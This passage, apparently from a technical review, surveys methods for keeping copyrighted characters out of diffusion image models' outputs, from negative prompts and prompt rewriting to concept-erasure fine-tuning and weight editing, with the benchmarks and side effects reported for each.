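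Forcing guidance on such a model damages the picture. Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues explain in *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025) that guidance works only if the two predictions have a similar layout. In a slow model they do, because both start from the same half-finished picture and each step changes it only slightly. In a fast model, a single step takes each prediction most of the way to a finished picture. One might have a plumber on the left and the other Mario on the right, and subtracting the second from the first leaves Mario's outline in the background instead of removing him. When Guo and Du tried guidance on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, with four steps and a negative prompt of "lake" for a winter landscape, the lake stayed and the trees came out in garish colours.

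Some slower models lack negative prompts too. Chen and colleagues list FLUX.1-dev, which they ran with 25 steps, as having no support for this kind of guidance. According to *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025), Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX, and Stability AI have released distilled models that take the guidance scale as an extra input. Such a model imitates the result of guidance in one prediction, so it makes no second prediction that could use the unwanted text.

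Two methods restore negative prompts by working inside the network, in the attention layers that carry the text into the picture. Chen and colleagues calculate the attention output for each text and move away from the unwanted one:

$$\tilde Z = Z^+ + \phi\,(Z^+ - Z^-)$$

The method applies the same guidance formula to the outputs $Z^+$ and $Z^-$ of an attention layer instead of to two predicted pictures. It then limits the size of the result and blends it with $Z^+$, so that it stays close to values the network can handle. In the paper's examples, it removes glasses and a tiger from pictures by FLUX.1 schnell. However, the measurements used the negative prompt "Low resolution, blurry", so they mostly show that picture quality improved.

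Guo and Du feed the prompt and a text describing what to avoid into the same attention layer, then reverse the sign of the second text's contribution. The more a region of the picture resembles the unwanted thing, the more weight the layer gives that text there, and the stronger the correction. In their test of 200 deliberately hard pairs of prompts, such as a bicycle without wheels, the method scored 0.420 for leaving out the unwanted part, or 0.545 at a stronger setting. Earlier methods on fast models scored 0.320 to 0.380, and ordinary guidance on slower models scored 0.300.

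Neither paper tested copyrighted characters, but the low score for ordinary guidance suggests that it may fail to remove them. A character the user asks for, such as Mario, is central to the request and therefore much harder to remove than a detail.

Newer models still use negative texts. *Rethinking Classifier-Free Guidance in On-Policy Diffusion Distillation* (July 2026) describes how, in many models, the unwanted prediction uses a different text but keeps any reference image the user supplied. So a slow, undistilled model will often accept a negative prompt, while a fast version usually needs one of the methods above. If a user uploads a picture of Mario, the picture influences both predictions, so the negative text may do little to counter it.

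### PREGen: choosing the most generic picture

An image model draws something different each time, and Chiba-Okabe and Su's method, PREGen, takes advantage of this. It draws several pictures and gives the user one of the more ordinary ones, which is unlikely to show Mario.

To decide what counts as ordinary, they estimate how original a picture $c$ is by comparing it with $n$ pictures that the model draws from the same prompt:

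$$\text{Originality}(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(c, y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ are the drawn pictures and $d$ is the cosine distance between CLIP embeddings. Mickey Mouse should score high among pictures of "a mouse" because few mice look like him. Chiba-Okabe and Su chose this measure partly because copyright gives more protection to works that differ more from what is common.

PREGen draws several pictures, calculates each one's average distance from the others, and keeps the picture with the lowest average. It doesn't need a picture of Mario for comparison. Suppose it draws three ordinary plumbers and one Mario. If the plumbers are at a distance of 0.2 from each other and 0.5 from Mario, each plumber has an average of (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.5)/3 = 0.3 and Mario has an average of 0.5, so PREGen keeps a plumber.

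The same rule fails if most of the pictures show Mario. Suppose three Marios are at a distance of 0.1 from each other and one plumber is at 0.5 from all of them. Each Mario's average distance from the other pictures is about 0.23 and the plumber's is 0.5, so the rule picks a Mario. Chiba-Okabe and Su found that Stable Diffusion XL's pictures for the prompt "an Italian plumber" tend to resemble Mario. By their measure, a picture of Mario was less original than the model's typical output for that prompt.

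They therefore combine the choice with rewriting:

1. GPT-4 rewrites the user's prompt, using He and colleagues' instruction.
2. GPT-4 then writes 20 variations of the result, in four batches of five. Within a batch it receives the variations it has already written, which encourages it to write something different.
3. The image model draws one picture for each variation, with the character's name and five LAION keywords as the negative prompt.
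4. The program returns the picture with the lowest average distance from the other 19.

A single rewrite may contain a phrase that strongly suggests the character. Using 20 different prompts makes such a phrase less likely to dominate.

Chiba-Okabe and Su compared PREGen with rewriting plus a negative prompt on the CopyCat characters. The table shows DETECT.

| Prompt and model | No safeguard | Rewriting + negative prompt | PREGen |
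|---|---|---|---|
| Name, Playground v2.5 | 39.3 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Name, PixArt-α | 28.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Name, Stable Diffusion XL | 41.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Description, Playground v2.5 | 13.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Description, PixArt-α | 13.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Description, Stable Diffusion XL | 13.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

When the prompt was a name, PREGen more than halved the number of characters that the simpler combination let through, a reduction of between one and three out of 50. That difference is small for a test with an imperfect judge, although PREGen did better on all three models. The counts in the two papers aren't directly comparable because the judge here was GPT-4o rather than GPT-4V, which may be why Playground starts at 39.3 instead of 30.33.

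It is also unclear how much the choice of picture contributes. Drawing more batches had no obvious effect on DETECT, so choosing from 20 pictures protected about as well as choosing from five. Most of the protection may come from the extra variety in the prompts. The paper doesn't compare choosing the best picture with returning one of the 20 at random, which would have been useful.

Chiba-Okabe and Su tested the selection itself in a separate experiment, in which the method chose 250 of 10,000 pictures. The selected pictures were, on the whole, less similar to the copyrighted character. They add that none of the five pictures most similar to Mario was selected, but this is weak evidence, because picking 250 pictures at random would also have missed all five about 88% of the time.

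PREGen takes considerably more computation because it draws 20 pictures, discards 19, and calls the language model 21 times instead of once. Playground took 5.1 seconds per picture in He and colleagues' set-up with two A100 graphics cards, so drawing 20 pictures one after another would take about 100 seconds. Chiba-Okabe and Su report that with two batches, or ten pictures, PREGen matched or beat the simpler combination on both DETECT and CONS.

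A company willing to draw ten pictures could also run an image detector on each and return one that passes. This would target the character directly, whereas PREGen avoids anything unusual, including harmless details the user asked for. PREGen's pictures also matched the user's prompt less well. On Playground, the match score was 0.733 without any safeguard, 0.549 with rewriting and a negative prompt, and 0.504 with PREGen. Chiba-Okabe and Su also warn that always returning the most typical picture could reinforce stereotypes about groups of people.

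### Guardians of Generation: blending two prompts

If a user asks for Mario on a bicycle in the rain, rewriting the prompt may remove some of the scene along with the character. *Guardians of Generation* (Roy, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) keeps part of the original prompt in the guidance to limit this loss.

Their system first checks the prompt against a list of protected concepts with an embedding comparison and a language model. If either flags it, a language model rewrites the prompt, and the system repeats the check until the rewrite passes. It then blends the embeddings of the two prompts:

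$$\phi_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,\phi_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\phi_{\text{rewritten}}$$

The blend replaces the wanted text in the guidance formula. The model follows the original prompt at $\alpha = 0$ and only the rewrite at $\alpha = 1$. Roy and colleagues found that the generated images avoided the protected concept once $\alpha$ reached about 0.7, where the original prompt still contributes 30% of the blend.

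The tests covered 33 concepts: 11 cartoon characters, eight famous people, eight logos and six paintings. Each concept had three prompts of increasing length, from "Show me a Mario" to elaborate scenes. The models were Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1-dev. With $\alpha$ at 0.7, DETECT for Stable Diffusion XL was between 1 and 9 across seven guidance scales. With $\alpha$ at 0.65, DETECT for FLUX.1-dev was between 3 and 7.

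These counts are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the total they are out of or the counts without the safeguard. They range from 1 to 9 with no clear pattern as the guidance scale rises, so much of the variation is probably chance. It is also unclear how the method worked on FLUX.1-dev, since the formula requires a second prediction that this model doesn't normally make.

A test with descriptions of the 11 cartoon characters is more informative because it varies the blend. On FLUX.1-dev, DETECT was 8 at $\alpha = 0.60$ and 0.65, 3 at 0.70, and 2 at 0.75. CONS was highest at 0.70, with 0.74, and fell to 0.67 at 0.75. As expected, giving the rewritten prompt more weight reduced the number of characters detected. Roy and colleagues don't report DETECT for the rewritten prompt alone, so their results don't show how much less protection the blend gives.

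The method is also slow. On one A6000 graphics card, the time per picture rose from 36 to 185 seconds for Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 39 to 188 for Stable Diffusion XL, and from 57 to 251 for FLUX.1-dev. Blending two embeddings takes almost no time, so the repeated checks and rewrites are the more likely cause. A faster language model could probably remove most of the added time.

### Putting a generic substitute in the character's place

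Roy and colleagues blend the whole prompt, even though only "Mario" is a problem in "Mario riding a bicycle". *Erase but Preserve* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) replaces only the character's name and leaves the embeddings of the other words unchanged.

To steer the model away from a character, Li and colleagues need a concept to replace it with. "Cat" is an obvious substitute for "grumpy cat", but Snoopy and Donald Duck have no such neutral equivalent, so the researchers train an artificial word for each character. Its embedding doesn't correspond to any real word, but the image model draws it as a figure of roughly the right shape without the character's distinctive details.

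Training adjusts this embedding towards two goals, without changing the image model:

- **The same outline.** The model starts a picture of the character, then estimates the finished picture twice, once with the character's name and once with the substitute. Training makes the blurred versions of these two estimates as similar as possible.
- **Different details.** The researchers take a real picture of the character and add enough noise to hide the details but not the overall shape. Training then makes the model as bad as possible at removing that noise when its text is the substitute, so the substitute can't bring the details back.

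When a prompt contains a listed name, the system swaps in the substitute's embedding. It also adjusts the tokens that mark the end of the text and fill the unused space, because these also carry information about the character. A recognition model identified the character in 12.7% of pictures made without this adjustment and 6.0% of those made with the full method.

The system lets the model begin with the original prompt, measures how much the blurred picture changes from step to step, and makes the swap once the layout has settled. In one example, this happened a little over a quarter of the way through. The finished picture therefore keeps the composition it would have had with the character. Swapping from the first step reduced recognition further, to 3.0%, but changed the rest of the picture much more.

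Li and colleagues tested this on 80 animation characters that diffusion models can draw reliably, generating 100 pictures of each from prompts written by GPT-4o. They used two image-recognition models, LLaVA-1.5 and BLIP-3, to check whether the character was present. SSIM measures how similar a picture's structure is to that of the version made without a safeguard, with 1 meaning identical.

| Method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Recognised by LLaVA-1.5 | Recognised by BLIP-3 | SSIM |
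|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 66.9% | 64.7% | 1 |
| Negative prompt | 11.1% | 11.5% | 0.384 |
| TraSCE, a refined negative prompt | 9.5% | 5.7% | 0.347 |
| Substitute | 6.0% | 4.0% | 0.467 |

The substitute removed more characters than a plain negative prompt and preserved more of the picture. It also worked on newer models. LLaVA-1.5 recognised 5.6% of the characters in images from Stable Diffusion XL and 7.9% in images from Z-Image, a late-2025 model that uses flow matching.

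The plain negative prompt did far better here than with names in CopyCat, where more than three-quarters of the recognisable characters remained. The prompts may explain part of the difference. If the negative prompt was the character's name, as in CopyCat, it shared only that name with GPT-4o's scene descriptions, so guidance could still strengthen the rest of the description. The image models and guidance settings also differed.

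A company can adjust how much of the character remains by mixing the two embeddings. Minnie Mouse became recognisable again with only a small share of her own embedding, while Stitch, the blue alien from *Lilo & Stitch*, needed a larger share. The system can also replace several characters in one picture, which *InGuard* can't do, although Li and colleagues support this only with examples.

The method's main limitation is that it looks for listed names. The prompt "videogame, plumber" contains no listed name to replace, so a service would still need prompt rewriting and negative prompts to handle descriptions. Each new character also requires a reference picture and its own round of training, and models with different text encoders need different substitutes.

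Keeping the outline could be a problem for some characters. It probably does little harm for Mario, whose clothes and face identify him, but Mickey Mouse's round ears are recognisable even in silhouette. Two recognition models may fail to detect a likeness that a person would see at once.

### What an outside user can apply

Most of these methods require control over the image model. Users of a closed service, including developers who build apps on it, can't change the embeddings, the guidance formula or the attention layers, so they can't use *Guardians of Generation*, the trained substitutes or either method for fast models. They can use a negative prompt only if the service has a field for one, and He and colleagues note that DALL·E didn't. Typing "without Mario" into the ordinary prompt is a poor replacement, because the model may respond to the name and ignore the "without".

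An outside developer can still rewrite prompts before sending them, and can carry out most of PREGen by requesting a picture for each of several rewrites, computing the CLIP embeddings on another computer and keeping the most typical picture. The developer would have to pay for all the pictures and, on a service like DALL·E, do without the negative prompt. Chiba-Okabe and Su didn't test PREGen without a negative prompt, so this version would probably let more characters through than their results suggest.

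Anyone running an open model can choose whether to use any of these methods. A company that releases its model for download can't rely on users to add a negative prompt against Mario, so it would have to remove him from the weights before release.

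## Fine-tuning a named character out of the model

A company could try to keep a character out of the weights by training a new model without pictures of that character, but this is rarely practical. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers removed explicit pictures from the training data. Training took 150,000 hours of graphics-card time, and the new model still drew 417 pictures with exposed body parts on 4,703 test prompts, compared with 796 for version 1.4.

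Concept erasure instead changes the finished model, either by fine-tuning it (a short extra round of training) or by editing its weights directly. To erase Spider-Man, a company first has to identify what in the model counts as Spider-Man, then change the weights so that his name no longer produces him. Spider-Man is mostly an illustration here, because the best measurements are for other characters, such as Batman and the Hulk.

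### Identifying Spider-Man inside the model

The easiest way to identify Spider-Man is by his name, which is all Gandikota and colleagues' method needs, because the model already connects it with his appearance. The drawback is that a character has several names, so a company would probably also want to include "Spiderman" and "Peter Parker", and check that misspellings don't still generate him.

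Example pictures help when a character's name is ambiguous or the text encoder represents it poorly. *Forget-Me-Not* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) optionally starts with textual inversion, which uses a few pictures to find an embedding that makes the model draw what they show. The method then erases that embedding instead of a word. In the paper's tests, the embedding often identified the concept more precisely than the name did.

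A company can also look for the layers that carry the character. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, did this for 31 copyrighted characters, including Batman. They worked with three newer models, FLUX, PixArt-α and SANA, which consist of a stack of similar blocks. For each block, they measured how strongly the character's name affects the picture:

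$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \left\| \sum_{h} \text{attn}^h_{i,j}\, v^h_j\, W^h_o \right\|$$

Here $\text{attn}^h_{i,j}$ is the attention weight from region $i$ of the picture to token $j$, $v^h_j$ is the token's content, and $W^h_o$ is a matrix that converts this content into a change to the picture. The sum runs over the parallel attention operations in the block. A token matters if its weight is large and its content converts into a large change.

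Zarei and colleagues averaged these values over many prompts and picked the blocks with the highest averages. To check their choice, they gave those blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character walking through a desert", while the rest of the model received "the Batman walking through a desert". If the chosen blocks contain the information needed to draw Batman, he should disappear from the image. In FLUX, this method removed copyrighted characters much more effectively than it removed animals, which suggests that the model stores characters in fewer places.

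Fine-tuning can then concentrate on those blocks. Zarei and colleagues tested this on the styles of 30 artists. Changing only five of PixArt-α's 28 blocks removed the styles about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, was 15% to 20% faster, used about 30% less memory, and did less damage to other styles. They didn't test erasure on characters, but a similar benefit is reasonable to expect given the results for Batman and the others.

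### Pushing the prediction away from Spider-Man

Gandikota and colleagues want the retrained model to draw a picture less often the more the original model associates it with the unwanted concept:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

$P_{\theta^*}(x)$ is the original model's probability of drawing picture $x$, $P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the picture shows concept $c$, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose two pictures are equally likely under the original model, but one has a 90% chance of being Spider-Man and the other a 10% chance. After erasure with $\eta = 1$, the second picture is nine times as likely as the first.

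Nobody can compute these probabilities for every possible picture, but a diffusion model's noise predictions contain the same information. The formula then becomes a training target:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t)\right]$$

The right side of the equation uses two predictions from a frozen copy of the original model, one with the text "Spider-Man" and one without text. If the prediction is (0.5, 0.2) without text and (0.4, 0.6) for Spider-Man, the name changes it by (−0.1, 0.4). With $\eta = 1$, the target is (0.6, −0.2), which is the same distance from the no-text prediction in the opposite direction. This is much like using a negative prompt, except that training builds the subtraction into the weights.

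In each training step, the model being trained partly draws a picture of Spider-Man, the frozen copy makes its two predictions, and training moves the first model's prediction for "Spider-Man" towards the target. Gandikota and colleagues repeat this 1,000 times. They need no training pictures because the model generates its own.

The effect of fine-tuning depends on which weights it changes. The cross-attention layers feed the prompt into the image generation process, so changing only those mainly affects prompts that contain the name. The other layers help draw a thing even when the prompt doesn't mention it. When Gandikota and colleagues changed those layers to erase Van Gogh's style, they also degraded other artists' styles. They therefore recommend changing the cross-attention layers to erase named styles and the other layers to erase nudity and objects.

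Spider-Man falls somewhere between these cases. Changing the cross-attention layers might still let users generate him by describing him, while changing the other layers could degrade images of every superhero in a red and blue suit. The method also doesn't specify what the model should draw instead of him.

### Turning Spider-Man into an ordinary superhero

In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) train the model to treat the unwanted concept like a broader or similar one they choose, called the anchor. In their tests, the anchor was "dog" for Snoopy, "fish" for Nemo from *Finding Nemo*, and "robot" for R2-D2 from *Star Wars*. The natural anchor for Spider-Man would be "superhero".

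To erase him this way, a company would follow these steps:

1. A language model writes 200 prompts that contain the word "superhero".
2. The image model draws 1,000 pictures from them.
3. A program replaces "superhero" with "Spider-Man" in each prompt.
4. Training adds noise to the pictures and teaches the model to make the same prediction for both versions of the prompt.

The objective for the last step is

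$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[w_t\,\big\|\,\text{sg}\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, a, t)\right] - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\,\big\|\right]$$

where $a$ is the prompt with the anchor, $c$ is the prompt with the character, $x_t$ is the noisy picture and $w_t$ is a weight for each noise level. "sg" means that training treats the anchor's prediction as fixed. Without it, the model could also satisfy the objective by making "superhero" look more like Spider-Man.

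Kumari and colleagues add an ordinary training loss on pictures of the anchor, because erasing "Grumpy Cat" could otherwise damage "cat". They also tried training directly on mismatched pairs, such as the caption "photo of Grumpy Cat" with a picture of a random cat, but this took longer and worked worse for Nemo. A simpler method, training the model to draw the target as badly as possible, eventually produced noise. It also damaged BB-8 when the target was R2-D2.

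Training only the word embeddings removed the characters well, but slightly misspelled names still produced them. Training the cross-attention layers was more robust.

Choosing an anchor is harder for characters than for cats. Grumpy Cat disappeared whether the anchor was "British Shorthair cat" or "Felidae", the cat family. But "superhero" could easily make a model draw Superman, just as "videogame, plumber" makes it draw Mario. Using "superhero" as the anchor for Spider-Man could therefore replace one copyrighted character with another. For characters with no obvious anchor, Li and colleagues warn that a distant anchor, such as empty text, can leave the character partly visible and spoil the rest of the picture.

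### Forget-Me-Not and faster edits

Zhang, Wang and colleagues reduce the attention that the picture gives to the name. Their method, Forget-Me-Not, takes a reference picture of the character, adds noise and gives it to the model together with a prompt that contains the name. It then minimises

$$L = \sum_{a_t \in A_t} \left\| a_t^{[n]} \right\|^2$$

where $A_t$ contains the attention maps from all the cross-attention layers and $[n]$ picks out the part that belongs to the name. As the loss falls, the name has less and less influence on the picture. This takes as few as 35 training steps, or about 30 seconds.

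Attention weights add up to 1, so any weight the character's name loses goes to other tokens. If the weight on "Spider-Man" falls from 0.6 to 0.05 in some region of the image, the rest of the prompt gains 0.55. Forget-Me-Not doesn't control how that weight is distributed, so what replaces the character depends on the other words in the prompt. In its original form, the method also works only on models with cross-attention, which excludes newer designs like FLUX.

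Zhang, Wang and colleagues compare their method with deleting a name's tokens from the model's vocabulary. Deletion is instant, but it also affects other prompts that contain the same tokens. Deleting "Hillary Clinton" could make the model unable to draw Bill Clinton, and deleting "Spider-Man" could well worsen its images of ordinary spiders.

Later methods edit the weights directly, without a training loop. In cross-attention, the model multiplies each token's embedding by a matrix $W$ to get the content that enters the picture. A method called Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, changes this matrix so that the unwanted name gives the same result as an anchor, as *Concept Corrector* (2025) explains. In its basic form, it looks for the $W$ that minimises

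$$\sum_{c \in E} \left\| W c - W_{\text{old}}\, a_c \right\|^2 + \sum_{p \in P} \left\| W p - W_{\text{old}}\, p \right\|^2$$

$E$ contains the embeddings to erase, $a_c$ is the anchor for each one, and $P$ contains the embeddings to protect. The first sum maps "Spider-Man" to "superhero", and the second leaves "Batman" unchanged. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution that a computer can find in one calculation.

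A single edit may leave other embeddings that still produce the character. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) therefore introduces RECE, which starts with a UCE edit, finds such an embedding, erases it, and repeats. RECE uses three rounds for inappropriate content and one for artistic styles.

The two sums can also conflict, because Spider-Man and Batman have similar embeddings. *SPEED* (2025) restricts the edit to changes that don't affect the protected concepts. Suppose Batman's embedding is (1, 0) and Spider-Man's is (0.8, 0.6). A change that depends only on the second entry leaves Batman unchanged, since his second entry is 0, but can still give Spider-Man any result the company wants. With real embeddings, SPEED erased 100 concepts within five seconds. There are only so many such changes, though, so protecting a very long list of characters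 should be harder.

Fuchi and Takagi (2024), in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, edit the text encoder instead. Their method uses a few real pictures of each concept and takes about ten seconds to erase it. They don't specify an anchor, and the edited model tends to shift to a similar concept without one.

### How researchers measure success

A successful erasure removes the character, leaves related characters alone and doesn't make pictures worse. Kumari and colleagues used CLIP embeddings to check whether a picture was closer to the name of the erased character or to the anchor. They ran a similar test on related concepts, such as BB-8 when R2-D2 had been erased. Many later papers measure picture quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of two sets of pictures. A lower FID means the sets are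 more alike.

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Dataset and Benchmark for Copyright Infringement Unlearning from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, built a benchmark specifically for copyright. It includes 200 pictures of animated characters and other creations from Wikipedia, as well as portraits, paintings and licensed illustrations. A program turns each picture into a text prompt, and Stable Diffusion draws nine pictures per original. Ma and colleagues then measure how similar these are to the original, before and after erasure:

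$$CM = 1 - \text{Norm}\left(M_{\text{sem}} \times M_{\text{style}}\right)^2$$

$M_{\text{sem}}$ is the difference between the CLIP embeddings of the two pictures. $M_{\text{style}}$ is the difference between their textures and colours, measured with four layers of an image-recognition network. "Norm" limits the product to between 1 and 50 and divides it by 49. A product of 10 gives a similarity of about 0.96, and 40 gives about 0.33. Successful erasure should lower the score. The benchmark also measures how much less closely the picture matches its prompt, and uses FID to check for damage to the model.

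A recognition test suits characters better than this similarity score. Because the score multiplies the two differences, a picture with exactly the same style as the original gets the highest similarity score whatever it shows. The score also compares each picture with one original, so a recognisable Spider-Man in a new pose could pass as safe.

Newer tests also use more varied prompts. *Unlearn in Context* (2026) tests the erasure of Mario on 1,000 pictures at five levels of context, from "A photo of Mario" to prompts such as "A photo of Mario jumping pipe with Princess Peach". Another 1,000 prompts check whether the model can still draw ten other characters, including Batman, Iron Man and the Hulk. The easiest level resembles the prompts that older methods use in training, so testing only at that level could make a method look much better than it is.

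### Results for superheroes and cartoon characters

The closest thing to a measured Spider-Man test is in *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (2025), where Zhang, Jin and colleagues erased the Hulk, Superman, Wolverine, Captain America and Batman from FLUX.1 schnell. The table shows how often the character remained recognisable, how well pictures matched their prompts, and the FID.

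| Method | Character recognised | Match with prompt | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 100% | 0.31 | 40.4 |
| Gandikota and colleagues | 81% | 0.21 | 46.9 |
| Kumari and colleagues | 11% | 0.19 | 96.5 |
| Zhang, Jin and colleagues | 10% | 0.31 | 44.4 |

Neither of the 2023 methods was good enough. Gandikota and colleagues' method left the superheroes in four out of five pictures. Kumari and colleagues' method removed most of them but badly damaged the model, more than doubling its FID.

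Zhang, Jin and colleagues' own method looks only at the finished picture:

$$L = \left\| F_\theta(x_T, c) - F_{\theta'}(x_T, \varnothing) \right\|^2 + \beta \left\| F_\theta(x_T, n) - F_{\theta'}(x_T, n) \right\|^2$$

Here $F$ is the whole drawing process from noise to picture, $\theta'$ is the original model, $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt and $n$ is a harmless one. The first part trains the model to treat "Spider-Man" as an empty prompt, and the second keeps its response to harmless prompts unchanged. Training selects neurons to switch off instead of adjusting weights. The older methods correct every step of the drawing, which Zhang, Jin and colleagues blame for much of the damage. But five characters are a small sample, and a company would want to see the same result on less famous ones.

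The older methods did better on an older model. Li and colleagues tested four of them on their 80 animation characters with Stable Diffusion 1.4, which produced a recognisable character in 66.9% of pictures before erasure. They tried each method with a general anchor (empty text or "toy") and with the artificial substitute trained for each character. The fourth method, MACE, combines a direct edit with small sets of extra weights.

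| Method | Recognised, general anchor | Recognised, trained substitute |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 9.6% | 7.2% |
| Gandikota and colleagues | 36.0% | 13.6% |
| Kumari and colleagues | 6.0% | 3.2% |
| MACE | 9.0% | 17.5% |

The trained substitute improved three of the methods, so a good anchor seems to matter even for a method designed to work without one. It made MACE worse, and Li and colleagues don't explain why. For all four methods, it preserved more of the picture's structure, raising similarity scores from a range of 0.248 to 0.315 to a range of 0.302 to 0.382. Swapping in the substitute during drawing scored higher still, at 0.467, so a company that runs its own model would preserve more of the picture's structure that way.

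### Gaps in the erasure and damage to other concepts

Evidence from everyday objects suggests that a company could not remove hundreds of characters at once by erasing "superhero". Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested six erasure methods on 79 objects, which they sorted into 11 broad classes such as vehicles, food and furniture. They combined each object with sizes, colours and materials to get 5,056 prompts, such as "a small red wooden car".

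After a broad class was erased, most of its members could still be generated. In seven of the 11 classes, the erased class still appeared in more than 80% of pictures when the prompt named a specific member, whichever erasure method was used. For vehicles, such as cars and bicycles, the rate was 92% to 95%, compared with 96% before erasure. Kitchen items and indoor objects were the easiest to remove, but they still appeared in 57% to 66% of pictures.

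This is probably because the methods mostly change what one text produces, and "car" is a different text with its own link to pictures of cars. By the same logic, erasing "superhero" should leave "Spider-Man" intact, so a company has to erase each character by name.

Even erasing a specific object didn't remove it completely. Models with "bird" erased still drew a red bird on request. Across all the prompts that contained an erased object, the object still appeared in 23% to 34% of pictures, compared with 93% before erasure. A model with Spider-Man erased could similarly still draw him when asked for "Spider-Man in a black suit", although nobody has tested this.

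The methods also damaged things they were supposed to leave alone. The original model drew other objects correctly in about 92% of pictures, but the edited models did so in only 53% to 67%. The more similar an object was to the erased one, the worse the damage. After "blue couch" was erased, for example, the models could no longer draw a blue chair. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) also found that existing methods harm image quality and unrelated concepts. Such damage would be a serious problem for a company with a licence for Iron Man but not for Spider-Man.

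Attributes of the erased object also moved to other things in the picture. When the prompt asked for a wooden bench and a bird, the bench disappeared and the bird became wooden. The second object took on the first one's attribute in about 35% of pictures before erasure and in 52% to 62% afterwards. The attention maps suggest that, with the bench gone, the influence of the word "wooden" shifted to the bird. If a prompt asks for Spider-Man in a red and blue suit next to a policeman, the policeman might end up wearing the suit.

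Saha and colleagues found that erasing an object's variants one after another, such as "red couch" and then "large couch", removed the object more reliably than erasing all 63 variants at once. For a character, this would mean separate rounds for his costumes and aliases, which would take more time and probably do more damage to the model.

### Whether the character is gone or only detached from his name

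Most erasure methods change what a particular text produces, according to *VisualErase* (2026). Such a method could stop the name "Spider-Man" from producing the character while the model keeps everything it learned about how he looks. After Kumari and colleagues erased Van Gogh's name, for example, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced his famous picture, so they had to erase that phrase too.

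*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) used four kinds of test and found that erasure methods work in two ways. Some steer the model away from a concept but leave its knowledge of the concept in place, while others destroy that knowledge. Destroying it should be harder to undo, but is also more likely to damage related concepts.

Descriptions are a good test of whether a character has been removed, because they can still produce the character when the name no longer works. *Continuous Concepts Removal in Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (2024) used them to test the removal of Spider-Man. After erasing his name, the researchers prompted the model for an acrobatic superhero who clings to walls, shoots webs from his wrists and wears a red and blue suit with a web pattern. They then erased Super Mario from the same model and described a cheerful plumber in a red cap. The resulting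 pictures are encouraging evidence that the method can remove famous characters one after another, but the researchers give no success rates, and a handful of good pictures could easily be due to luck.

Parts of the knowledge can also survive. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* describes a language model trained to forget the Harry Potter novels. The model could still explain the rules of Quidditch, the wizards' sport, and name one of its balls, the Quaffle, but it attributed the game to Terry Pratchett's *Discworld* books.

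Erasing everything a model learned from official artwork might not remove a character. In the same paper's examples, CommonCanvas-XL-C, the model trained only on Creative Commons photographs, still gave SpongeBob yellow skin, two front teeth and a white shirt with a tie.

The 2023 papers disagree about how permanent erasure is. Gandikota and colleagues wrote that users can't get around it even if they have the weights, whereas Kumari and colleagues warned that such users could put the concept back. Later work supports the warning, and *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) describes erasure as fragile when someone fine-tunes the model again. For a downloadable model, erasure seems best treated as a way to prevent accidental pictures of Spider-Man and make deliberate ones less convenient.

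### Erasing thousands of concepts at once

A company that wants to protect itself against many studios needs to erase hundreds or thousands of characters, and the damage from each edit can add up. In *Erasing Thousands of Concepts*, a paper from the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, Seo, Lee and colleagues erased 2,072 concepts at once from Stable Diffusion 1.4: 430 characters, 949 celebrities and 693 artistic styles.

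Seo and colleagues leave the original text encoder and image model frozen and train a small add-on network. The embedding of a name such as Spider-Man changes with the rest of the prompt, so they put each name into 2,582 different sentences and collected the resulting embeddings. To identify a character, they describe the embeddings of its name with a statistical distribution that has four centres, so that it can cover several versions of the same character.

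Embeddings well inside the cloud count as the character, and those outside it should stay unchanged. Seo and colleagues measured the trade-off in setting this boundary in a smaller test with 50 celebrities. With a boundary that covers 70% of the cloud, a face detector still recognised the erased celebrities in 2.32% of pictures. At 90%, the boundary they chose, this fell to 0.24%, or three of 1,250 pictures. At 99.9%, it fell to 0.16%, but the detector recognised only 82.5% of the celebrities that the method should have kept, compared with 89.4% at the 90% boundary and 90.9% in the original model.

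The add-on then maps each cloud to a blend of three other concepts that are similar to the erased one but look different. A single replacement worked slightly better in the celebrity test, but Seo and colleagues preferred three because they wanted an anonymous result, and a single replacement could turn Spider-Man into another known character. Blending ten concepts raised the recognition rate to 3.92%.

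This solution may not avoid copyright problems. Seo and colleagues chose the replacement characters from the same list of 1,016 as the ones they erased, and many of those are probably copyrighted too. A blend of three superheroes could also keep a recognisable feature of one of them, even if it doesn't depict any particular character.

The add-on consists of eight small networks, called experts, and uses six of them for each input. This worked better than a single network of the same size. A plain linear layer left 7.89% of the celebrities recognisable, compared with 0.24% for the experts.

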